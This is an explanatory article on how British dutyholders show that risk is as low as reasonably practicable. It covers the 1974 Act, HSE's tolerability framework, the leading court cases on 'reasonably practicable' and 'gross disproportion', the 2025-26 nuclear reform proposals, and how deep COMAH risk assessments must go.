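# Demonstrating that risk is as low as reasonably practicable without quantifying it

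## The duty to reduce risk and who enforces it

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Engineers and regulators mostly say that the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company that runs a large chemical works, an oil platform or a nuclear reactor must also persuade a regulator, in writing, that its risks are that low.

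An argument that risk is as low as reasonably practicable often does not rest on a calculated probability of death. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Britain's main regulator of workplace and major-hazard safety. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's introduction for new staff, they can decide the great majority of cases by looking at established good practice. HSE keeps more formal techniques, such as cost-benefit analysis, for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. Demonstrations without a probability are therefore common in British regulation. They are harder to make where the possible harm is severe and there is no record of past failures from which to estimate a probability.

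### Hazard, risk and "reasonably practicable"

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, asbestos dust or a tank of chlorine. A risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, combined with how bad that harm would be. HSE wants companies to consider both, but accepts a likelihood expressed as a probability, a frequency or a word such as "negligible" or "significant". In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), its fullest statement of policy, HSE expects companies to deal only with hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Whether they must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad its consequences would be.

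The person or organisation that creates a risk is the "dutyholder", and is legally responsible for controlling it. The dutyholder must reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to reduce it. A dutyholder may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Some risk remains even with full compliance, and HSE warns its staff that accidents will sometimes happen where the risk is ALARP, because only stopping the activity removes the risk altogether.

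The statute uses the term SFAIRP, but ALARP is the term used in practice. HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting, as does the government in its principles for the nuclear industry, *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*.

### The 1974 Act

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Before the Act, British law on workplace safety consisted of many detailed rules, often specific to one kind of premises or machine. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that Parliament replace them with general duties. The main duties are in sections 2 and 3 of the Act. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees, and section 3 requires them to protect everyone else whom their business puts at risk, such as contractors, visitors and neighbours. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable".

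Wessex Water was prosecuted under both sections after a silo of treated sewage solids exploded at its plant at Avonmouth, near Bristol, in 2020. The explosion killed four people on the silo's roof, including a contractor and a 16-year-old apprentice. According to Duncan Lewis Solicitors' *Workplace Accident Claims* (2026), the company pleaded guilty to failing in its duties to its employees and to someone it did not employ, and to not complying with a safety notice issued in 2021.

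The Act sets out what dutyholders must achieve and lets them choose how, an approach lawyers and regulators call goal-setting. HSE argues that this gives industry a stable legal framework and leaves room for new technology, since a company with a better method need not wait for Parliament to rewrite a rule. But companies must judge for themselves what is reasonably practicable, and an inspector may disagree. They therefore find it harder to know whether they have complied than they would under a rule requiring a particular guard on a particular machine.

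The law supplements goal-setting with specific requirements for some dangerous substances and activities, and a few activities that could harm many people at once need the regulator's consent. Inspectors enforce all of this mostly by giving advice, but they can also serve an improvement notice, which orders changes, or a prohibition notice, which stops the work. Ignoring either notice is a crime. Courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, and HSE reports over 300 convictions from its prosecutions in 2024/25.

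### The regulators and the safety case

HSE shares the enforcement of the Act with local authorities, which generally cover shops, offices, warehouses and hotels. Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances also come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). These are enforced by a joint "competent authority" made up of HSE, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environment agencies of England, Scotland and Wales. According to *Control of major accident hazards (COMAH) offences*, HSE and ONR normally lead on risks to people's safety, and the Environment Agency leads on risks to the environment. HSE oversees safety on offshore oil and gas installations. ONR, which was part of HSE until 2014, licenses and inspects nuclear sites.

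All of these regimes require the operator to argue, with evidence, in a document that it has identified its major hazards and controls them. The document is called a safety report under COMAH and a safety case elsewhere. The requirement grew out of disasters. In June 1974, weeks before the Act became law, an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire killed 28 people. Two years later, a plant at Seveso, near Milan, released dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Community responded with the Seveso Directive of 1982, and from 1984 British regulations required the operators of the most hazardous sites to submit safety reports. COMAH replaced those regulations in 1999. Offshore, a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for each installation.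 He also wanted HSE to take over regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting the industry. The offshore regulations followed in 1992. Parliament had already introduced licensing for nuclear reactors in 1959, after the 1957 fire at Windscale.

### The tolerability of risk framework

A duty to reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate doesn't settle whether some risks are so high that they are unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them, or whether some are too low to be worth arguing over. HSE's answer came out of nuclear power. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, asked HSE in his 1986 report to publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear stations. HSE did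 so in 1988, and in *Reducing risks, protecting people* it extended the scheme to everything within the scope of the 1974 Act.

The framework sorts risks into three regions, with boundaries in terms of one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Risk of death a year, worker | Risk of death a year, member of the public | What the dutyholder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Cut the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
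| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Show, for this particular case, that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Show that the controls follow relevant, up-to-date codes and good practice |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because workers have some say in the risks they run and are paid for their work, while neighbours have the risk imposed on them. HSE calls a risk "tolerable", a weaker word than "acceptable", when society as a whole is willing to live with it in return for some benefit and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly.

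*Safer, Not Necessarily Safe* (Nisbet, 2026) reports HSE's figures for 2025/26. Across all industries, 0.37 workers per 100,000 were killed, or about 1 in 270,000 a year. In agriculture, forestry and fishing the rate was a little over eight per 100,000, or about 1 in 12,000 a year. The average British job therefore lies towards the bottom of the middle region, and even farming as a whole is well below the intolerable line. However, these averages understate the risk to the people most exposed, which is the risk HSE asks about, and they leave out deaths from occupational disease.

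Individual risk is an incomplete measure for major hazards, because a plant might expose each of its neighbours to a tiny chance of death and still be capable of killing hundreds of them in one accident. "Societal risk" is the relation between how often an accident happens and how many people it kills. *Reducing risks, protecting people* gives one figure for it, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE never settled how far to enforce reductions in societal risk. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for the assessors of chemical sites, the policy was not to enforce improvements where the only concern was societal. The companion document, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, required any measure that was reasonably practicable on the basis of either individual or societal risk. The difference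 would matter most for a hazard that poses a small risk to each of many people.

A risk in the middle region is not acceptable merely because it is below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE repeats from its 2001 document what people expect when they tolerate such a risk. They expect someone to have assessed it properly and used the results to choose the controls. They expect the remaining risk to be not unduly high and as low as reasonably practicable. They also expect periodic reviews, because new knowledge or equipment may have made a further step reasonable. A figure below the limit does not show that these expectations have been met. If a chemical works estimates the risk to its most exposed worker at 1 in 20,000, and a cheap valve would halve it, the works is breaking the law until it fits the valve. The operator must therefore demonstrate that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable by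 asking what more it could do and, for each answer, why it has not done it. The closer the risk is to the intolerable line, the more thorough the demonstration must be.

The framework also seems to reintroduce quantification, since nobody can place a risk in a region without some idea of its size. HSE limits the need for numbers in two ways. It has proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, such as accidents that kill. It also starts from the controls and, however low the risk estimate, expects them to meet at least the standard of relevant good practice. This means the precautions HSE already accepts for that hazard. A dutyholder who wants to stop at good practice on the ground that the risk is broadly acceptable still has to support that claim somehow.

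The support can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantified. A qualitative assessment describes in words how accidents could happen, how likely and serious they are, and what prevents them. A semi-quantitative assessment puts likelihood and severity into rough numerical bands, often a factor of ten wide, or scores the layers of protection. A quantified risk assessment (QRA) calculates how often accidents will happen and how many people they will harm. HSE expects more quantification as the risk rises.

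### Reducing a risk and showing that it has fallen

Sections 2 and 3 of the Act require a company to reduce the risk itself, through measures such as valves, alarms, training and maintenance. The safety-case regimes separately require it to show the regulator that these measures are enough. At the larger ("top tier") COMAH sites, this demonstration forms part of the safety report. Under HSE's approach, the dutyholder must make the demonstration but can choose how. HSE then assesses the argument, inspects the site to verify it, or both.

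A well-run plant may have sound controls but no convincing account of why they suffice. SLR Consulting's *All measures necessary* (2023) claims that legal action against COMAH sites often arises because the site cannot make its case, not because it is unsafe. SLR has an interest in this claim because it advises companies on such matters, but the mechanism is plausible, since goal-setting law leaves operators unsure what a sufficient argument looks like.

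The opposite failure is more dangerous. A company can produce a well-presented document about controls that do not work or that nobody uses. Nisbet tells company boards that policies, risk assessments and training records are largely irrelevant unless somebody implements them. In the nuclear industry, a government-appointed taskforce under John Fingleton recommended in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the safety case return to its original purpose as a document for the dutyholder's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". This criticism applies equally to demonstrations with and without numbers, since a calculation can also be written for the regulator and then ignored.

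### Where the guidance stands

The statute is settled, but HSE is reviewing its advice on how to apply it. It published its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in 2001 and made small changes in 2003. By June 2025 the guidelines were under review and HSE had moved the 2001 versions to the National Archives (HSE, 2025). It also plans to republish the tolerability framework as web pages without changing the principles. HSE says it still relies on the framework when it regulates, and refers readers to the archived 2001 text.

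The gap is wider for chemical sites. HSE has marked both the COMAH guidance and its companion policy as withdrawn, on pages it last updated on 30 January 2026. Neither page names a successor, and none has come to light. The COMAH guidance was already dated, since it valued a life in 2008 money. The withdrawal does not change the duty or the case law on which both documents drew. The documents remain detailed evidence of how HSE's assessors worked, and operators can learn a good deal from them but can no longer rely on them as current policy.

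ONR's own statement of method, *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making (RIRDM)*, also centres on the tolerability framework, but here the pressure for change is political. The Fingleton taskforce wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define what level of risk is tolerable. Ministers replied on 16 March 2026, promising an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework in nuclear work (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). By the end of September, the clarification of "risk definitions" was more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). ONR is meanwhile rewriting its Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria its inspectors apply to safety cases. Its public consultation closed on 18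 September, and it expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

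## What the courts require and who must prove it

Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act. The phrase came from older mining and factory laws, and judges had already been interpreting it for decades. HSE bases its guidelines for inspectors on court decisions and accepts that the courts ultimately decide whether a company has complied. It also acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance. The phrase's interpretation therefore depends largely on a few judgments, and the one HSE treats as the key case concerns a collapse in a coal mine.

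### Weighing the risk against the sacrifice

A miner, Edwards, died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and the claim against the mine's operator, the National Coal Board, reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an owner who broke that duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that if it had to shore up this road, it would have to shore up every road in every mine, which would cost too much.

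Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident occurs, the owner must make a computation that weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner discharges its burden of proof by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should receive.

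Only some of the roads needed support, and according to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an online encyclopaedia article, the Board lost because it had not weighed the cost of propping those roads against the danger in them. HSE now asks dutyholders for the same comparison. A company that rules out a measure across a whole system because of its cost must still check whether the measure is reasonable where the risk is high or the cost is low. HSE also disregards the company's finances, so a struggling firm cannot argue that it could not afford a measure that a richer one would have to take.

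In Marshall v Gotham (1954), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with precautions of doubtful value. A roof fall had killed a man in a gypsum mine. The cause was a slickenside, a rare type of smooth, hidden fracture in the rock that the usual test of tapping the roof did not reveal. The company could have propped the roof and did not, but the Lords found in its favour. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare and that propping would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. He added that props would not have given anything like complete protection and might have given the miners a false sense of security.

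In Lord Reid's view, a company must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. He added that courts should not lightly find a precaution unreasonable, because lives may be at stake. Lord Oaksey, in the same case, asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate" to the risk. He did not say "grossly disproportionate", and lawyers now argue about whether "grossly" belongs in the test.

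### Section 40 and the reverse burden

In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Section 40 of the 1974 Act changes this for any duty that Parliament has qualified with "practicable", "reasonably practicable" or "best practicable means". The accused has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, but only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

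David Davies, who ran a plant-hire business, was convicted under section 3 after a reversing vehicle crushed a self-employed subcontractor to death. He challenged section 40, arguing that it conflicted with the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. He wanted the court to interpret it more narrowly, so that an accused would only have to raise the issue with some evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

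In R v Davies (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the rule that the accused must prove they did all that was reasonably practicable. It reasoned that the Health and Safety at Work Act regulates people who have chosen to run a business that creates risks, and who can fairly be required to account for how they control them. The prosecution must still prove that the accused owed the duty and that the required standard of safety was not met. The other relevant facts are mostly known to the accused. A company knows what alternatives it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, and a prosecutor may have no way of finding out.

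The court also relied on Davies facing a fine rather than prison. That reason no longer applies, because the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 made imprisonment available for most of these offences. The court's other reasons still hold, and section 40 remains in force. Those reasons are more persuasive for a company with engineers and records than for an individual manager facing two years in prison over a decision that colleagues made.

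R v Chargot (2008) settled what the prosecution must prove before the burden passes to the employer. Shaun Riley died on a farm in Lancashire when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load. Nobody saw the accident. The House of Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to identify what they had done wrong. Sections 2 and 3 require employers to achieve a result, that people are not at risk from the work, and the prosecution need only prove that the employer did not achieve it. A death or injury at work will often be enough evidence of that. The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Lord Hope limited the duty to "material" risks, which any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones.

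Prosecutors can bring a case before any accident has happened. HSE cites a 1993 case about the Science Museum in London, in which the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, not actual danger. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The prosecution did not have to prove that anybody outside had breathed them in.

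Section 40 covers only criminal proceedings. A company that receives an improvement or prohibition notice can appeal to an employment tribunal. In a 2018 case about corroded stairways on one of Chevron's North Sea installations, the company had the metal tested after an inspector served a prohibition notice, and the metal passed. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal could take the result into account. A test done after a notice is served can therefore overturn it, but an employer on trial still has to justify what it did with the knowledge available at the time.

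### Proving the case without a probability

The courts have not required dutyholders to produce figures, although Asquith's words "computation" and "quantum" suggest arithmetic. In Marshall v Gotham, the Lords weighed the rarity of the danger against the considerable expense of precautions and the imperfect protection they would have given, without a numerical calculation. A dutyholder can therefore meet the legal test without estimating a probability. It needs evidence about the further measures it could have taken, and a reason for rejecting each one that would satisfy a court.

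Because the burden of proof is reversed, thin evidence about the risk counts against the company. If nobody knows how likely an accident was, the prosecution can still succeed without showing that it was likely, unless the company shows that a further measure would have been grossly disproportionate. The company cannot show this by saying that it was unable to estimate the risk.

A company can rule out some measures without knowing the probability of an accident. A measure may not work, as with the props that would have stopped few falls from slickensides. It may also create more danger than it removes, and HSE accepts that a company should not introduce a measure whose own risks, once controlled, exceed those it would prevent. It is harder to justify leaving out a cheap measure that would probably help by an unknown amount. Suppose a chemical works could fit a second, independent alarm to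 a storage tank for a few thousand pounds, and a spill could kill people living nearby. The operator can defend leaving the alarm out only by showing that the risk is tiny, which requires at least a rough upper limit on the probability. Without that limit, fitting the alarm is usually the safer choice, both legally and in engineering terms.

Asquith required the computation to be made before the accident, so the best evidence is a record from that time listing the options, the information available and the reasons for each choice. If a company first writes its justification after a death, others may suspect that its lawyers supplied it.

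The main duty under COMAH is to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, with no mention of practicability. Section 40 applies only to duties that contain one of the three qualifying phrases, so on its plain terms it does not cover this one. HSE nevertheless treats the COMAH duty as equivalent to reducing the risk of a major accident to ALARP. If a court agreed, the operator would gain a defence that the regulations do not state, and the court would have to decide whether the operator must prove it.

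No reported judgment seems to settle the question, and the answer may matter less in practice than it appears to. An operator has to make its case to the competent authority long before any trial. Prosecutors can also charge sections 2 and 3 of the Act alongside the COMAH duty, as they did after the Buncefield oil depot exploded in 2005, and section 40 clearly applies to those charges. An operator would be unwise to assume that the prosecution will have to prove a further measure was necessary.

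### The European challenge and the limits of foresight

The European Commission objected to limiting an employer's duty according to the sacrifice that prevention would require. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work obliges employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It lets member states relieve employers of responsibility only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided with all due care. The Commission argued that the British qualifier went well beyond these exceptions, because an employer could escape liability for a foreseeable accident by showing that prevention would have cost too much.

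The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, C-127/05, in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require member states to make employers liable without fault for every accident. It also held that the Commission had not shown that the British qualifier, as the courts applied it, prevented the directive from achieving its aims. The qualifier therefore survived, but the Court did not positively approve balancing money against safety.

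Foreseeability limits the British duty too, though judges have considered it at different stages of their reasoning. In *Austin Rover v Inspector of Factories* (1989), the House of Lords cited *Edwards v National Coal Board* and used foreseeability to judge what was reasonable. A flash fire had killed a contractor's employee who was cleaning a paint-spray booth at a car factory, after the contractor's men broke the agreed safety rules. The Lords held that Austin Rover did not have to guard its premises against misuse it had no reason to expect. In *R v HTM* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed an employer to argue that its workers' actions were unforeseeable when trying to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

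R v Tangerine Confectionery (2011) applied foreseeability at the earlier stage, where the prosecution must show a risk. The Court of Appeal accepted that a danger nobody could foresee is not a "risk" within the Act. But it did not require that the employer could have foreseen the particular accident. A worker had climbed into a sweet-making machine to clear a blockage, and it was enough that it was foreseeable that people might put themselves in danger in such a machine.

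These cases offer limited protection to a dutyholder with no past accidents. It need not guard against harms that nobody could reasonably imagine, but a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never caused an accident. A company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a hazard that specialists in its own field had already described. A harm can also be foreseeable when its likelihood cannot be estimated.

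### Must the disproportion be "gross"?

HSE took its test of gross disproportion from Edwards and interprets it as a deliberate bias towards safety. It also thinks this bias should grow with the risk, though it acknowledges that no authoritative case law supports that view. It insists, however, that the disproportion must always be gross.

In 2011 the UK Supreme Court questioned the test in a case about deafness. The claimant, Mrs Baker, worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971 to 1989 (Woods, *Case Comment*, 2011). The Court had to decide whether knitting companies were liable for hearing loss suffered before 1990, in negligence or under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable (*Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others*, 2011). The workers' daily exposure had been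 between 85 and 90 decibels, below the limit in an official code of practice from 1972.

The Court found for the employers by three to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) records. The majority held that an ordinary employer could rely on the 1972 code until the late 1980s. It also overruled Larner v British Steel, a Court of Appeal decision that had governed section 29 since 1993, as O'Leary notes in *Loud & clear?* (2011). Under Larner, foreseeability was not relevant to whether a workplace was "safe". After Baker, safety under section 29 depended on the knowledge and standards of the time.

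In paragraph 84 of the leading judgment, Lord Mance described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, which required the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". Lord Dyson and Lord Saville supported the result, but that does not by itself establish that they adopted this remark. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented.

The distinction matters because a higher court's reasoning binds lower courts only where the decision depended on it. The Fingleton taskforce reported in November 2025 that some people regard Lord Mance's comment as binding and others do not. There is a good argument that it is not, because the majority had already decided that the workplaces were safe by the standards of the day, so the employers would have won whatever the test for practicability. The comment also concerned the Factories Act, not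 sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, but Edwards did not arise under those sections either, as it was a case about the Coal Mines Act. Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, suggested soon after the judgment that Baker might affect the interpretation of statutes as well as claims for occupational illness.

HSE's guidelines still require gross disproportion, and they cite the COMAH regulations of 2015, so this version postdates Baker. The courts have had few opportunities to resolve the conflict. In 2013 Parliament ended most civil claims for breach of health and safety regulations, so questions about "reasonably practicable" now reach senior courts mainly through prosecutions, in which companies often plead guilty.

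### The proposal to replace the test

The pressure to resolve it has come from the nuclear industry. Fingleton's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce published an interim report in August 2025 in which many stakeholders complained that companies and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a way that encouraged risk aversion. In recommendation 8 of its final report, the taskforce called on the government to abolish the gross disproportion test through regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act.

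The new test would ask whether a measure is proportionate to the risk. It would take account of the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how many people it could hurt and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. It would add two considerations that Asquith's scale did not contain: any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity or restrict how or how far it takes place. The second closely follows the Compensation Act 2006, which lets judges consider the same thing in negligence claims. The wording came largely from the law firm Burges Salmon. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reported that the recommended test was "substantively identical" to one that his firm had submitted.

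The government published its response on 13 March 2026. Minhinick (2026), in *Building our nuclear nation*, observed that ministers accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but would not carry out every one as proposed. For example, on Recommendation 8, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers could tell what it meant in practice, which is a smaller step than abolishing the term. The response also states the test backwards, describing a duty to reduce risk provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, this would excuse a company from the measures most worth taking. It is probably a drafting slip, but a definition in law would need to avoid the same mistake.

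Ministers promised to consult by summer 2026 and to finish any changes before the end of the year. As of early October 2026, no consultation on the definition or proposed wording has come to light. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. On 28 July, barristers at 39 Essex Chambers published *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), which considered how the Bill might carry out recommendation 8 and did not mention a consultation. In September, World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers of their own plans to speed up licensing, but regulators cannot change the meaning of the Act. By the end of that month, only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, according to the assessment that Wangmo described.

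A full consultation may never appear. In a letter to fellow ministers, quoted in Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 67*, the Chancellor wrote that they should normally decide and act without one, unless a statute or fairness requires it or there is a good case for outside views. He also confirmed that the government still intends to implement all the taskforce's recommendations. A minister who makes regulations under section 50 without a proposal from the regulator must first consult the regulator and other appropriate bodies, but a clause in the Bill would carry no such requirement.

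### The arguments for and against

The case for change begins with the statute, which does not contain the word "gross". The Fingleton taskforce argued that other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion, and noted that the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie radiation law in most countries, refers to "proportionate" decisions. It also argued that the case law is inconsistent. This is correct, but its account of the history is doubtful. It presents gross disproportion as a later development than Lord Oaksey's "disproportionate" in Marshall v Gotham, although Edwards, which used gross disproportion, was decided five years before that case.

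The taskforce also said the way companies and regulators apply ALARP leads to expensive measures that achieve almost nothing. During the assessment of the Japanese-designed Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the developer added high-efficiency air filters to two ventilation systems. According to the taskforce, this cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. It said companies make such decisions partly because they find it easier to add a control than to argue with the regulator.

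These examples do not show that the word "gross" was at fault. If the filters' benefit was as small and their cost as high as the taskforce claims, the existing test already allowed the developer to refuse them. The taskforce itself explained that companies avoid confrontation and lack the quantitative arguments to win one, and a new statutory phrase would not fix either problem. NGO members of the ONR-NGO Forum had made a broader complaint about the interim report in *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025), objecting that the taskforce claimed to have evidence but presented none. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), likewise judged that the reforms as a whole rest on assumption and downplay safety risks, though they were not criticising this test in particular.

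The main argument for keeping "gross" is that estimates of risk are poor. HSE says that giving extra weight to the benefits compensates to some extent for imprecision in comparing them with the costs, and notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for rare, severe accidents. Without a probability, a company can often show that a cost is out of all proportion to a benefit, but it is much harder to show that the cost is slightly greater, and a test of simple proportionality would make more cases depend on that. The Fingleton taskforce criticised the industry's reliance on qualitative arguments, called for wider use of cost-benefit analysis, and gave this as a reason for clarifying the law.

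Another objection is that if guidance from the Secretary of State became a statutory factor, ministers who want more reactors built could influence what counts as proportionate. Defenders of the reform can answer that elected politicians are better placed than inspectors to decide how much safety the public should pay for, and that the likelihood and scale of harm would remain among the factors. They have a point, but the same ministers would also be promoting the industry, which is the conflict of interest that Lord Cullen wanted to remove offshore after Piper Alpha.

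The government's definition would apply only to the nuclear industry, but "reasonably practicable" appears in the 1974 Act, which covers almost every workplace. The same words would then have two meanings, even for companies on neighbouring sites. If the definition were general instead, 39 Essex Chambers expects that it could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act. The barristers also think that Parliament may have to amend the Act or grant a new power, because the conflicting case law makes it uncertain whether regulations alone would be enough.

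Until Parliament acts, dutyholders in every industry should assume in their demonstrations that the disproportion must be gross. Their regulators still apply that test, and an argument that satisfies it would also satisfy the milder one.

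## Deciding how deep the risk assessment must go

Before starting a demonstration, a dutyholder must decide how much analysis the case needs. The assessment can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or fully quantified. Rushton and Finch (2018) explain in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that the resulting documents differ enormously in length. In the shortest kind, the dutyholder states that recognised good practice covers the whole activity and that it follows that practice. In the longest, the dutyholder checks how much of the activity good practice covers, closes any gaps, searches for further measures, and either adopts each one or justifies not adopting it.

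### What COMAH requires of upper-tier sites

Operators of "upper tier" sites, which HSE used to call "top tier", make their COMAH demonstration in a safety report. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the operator must demonstrate, among other things, that it has a working accident prevention policy and safety management system, has identified the major hazards and possible accident scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit the harm.

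Schedule 3 of the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires upper-tier operators to describe the events that could trigger each accident scenario, including operating faults, accidents at neighbouring sites, and natural causes such as earthquakes and floods. They must also assess the extent and severity of the consequences, with maps or equivalent descriptions. For likelihood, they may give either a probability or the conditions under which the accident might occur.

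### HSE's rule for COMAH sites

The regulations do not specify how detailed the assessment should be. HSE addressed this in its COMAH guidance for assessors, which it has since withdrawn. The guidance is undated, but it draws on research from 2008/9 and uses the numbering of the 1999 regulations, so HSE probably wrote it between 2009 and 2015.

In that guidance, HSE told assessors that the depth of analysis should match the scale and nature of the site's hazards and the risks to the people and environment around it. A chlorine plant beside a housing estate therefore needed a deeper assessment than a small solvent store in open country. The required depth also rose with the level of risk before the operator applied any additional measures. A qualitative assessment was enough at the low end, and HSE expected gradually more calculation as the risk rose, up to a full QRA near the intolerable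 region.

HSE applied the same principle to the rest of the demonstration. The higher the risk, the more effort an operator had to put into finding further measures, and an elaborate calculation did not make up for considering only a few options.

Depth could also vary between accidents at one site. HSE described how some operators identified every major accident, judged the significance of each qualitatively, and chose a representative subset for detailed study. They plotted the subset on a chart of likelihood against consequences, with error bands, and divided the chart into the three tolerability regions. In the middle region, they took the most frequent accidents in each severity band and looked for measures beyond good practice. In the lowest region, they only compared their controls with the relevant standards. HSE accepted that studying every accident at once might be impractical,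 and suggested that operators could examine the rest in a rolling programme before their next safety report.

### Screening by the largest possible number of deaths

A full QRA of a chemical works takes time and a high level of technical skill, and HSE acknowledged that operators had been reluctant to do one. It therefore gave its assessors a quick way to check whether an operator's assessment was deep enough. The assessor started with Nmax, the largest number of people that an accident at the site could kill, which the operator already had to estimate when assessing the severity of consequences. The assessor then combined Nmax with the frequency of that accident to get a rough indicator of societal risk. HSE had a tool for this called ARICOMAH, and a more refined one, QuickFN, for common substances such as chlorine.

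HSE calibrated the indicator from its one published criterion for societal risk, an accident that kills 50 or more people with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. It assumed that the frequency at the upper boundary multiplied by the number of deaths is always 0.01 a year. An accident killing 200 or more people therefore reaches the upper boundary at 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE placed the boundary of the broadly acceptable region about a hundred times lower, at about 1 in 2 million a year for the same accident. If the result was low enough, HSE might require nothing further. A higher result pointed to a site-specific risk assessment and a fuller demonstration. HSE warned inspectors that the inputs could be very uncertain and told them to treat the result only as an indication.

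Good practice alone was enough when the operator could show that the societal risk was broadly acceptable, allowing for uncertainty, and when no person or group faced a relatively high individual risk that was not ALARP. HSE explained in its companion policy that it was cautious because most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public, so an operator could follow the guidance fully and still do too little to protect people living nearby.

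### The industry guideline on human harm

In 2020, trade associations asked HSE to clarify what it expected from these assessments. A lack of guidance in areas such as tolerability had led some operators to misunderstand the requirements and use inappropriate methods, according to Neilson, HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment, and Nicholls, who runs a risk consultancy, in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*. A working group of operators, trade associations, consultants and regulators began drafting a guideline in September 2021 under the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum and planned to publish it in the first half of 2026.

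The guideline is meant for all COMAH businesses, from a site storing a single fuel to a complex chemical plant. In the process that Neilson and Nicholls presented, the operator lists the potential major accidents and records a simple explanation for each one it screens out. To justify screening one out, it may first have to estimate how far the harm would reach and how severe it would be. For the accidents that remain, it models the consequences and draws contours on a site map to show where people could be killed or seriously injured. It then estimates how often each accident would happen, adds up the risk from all of them for the job most at risk on the site and for the most exposed places outside, and compares the totals with HSE's tolerability limits.

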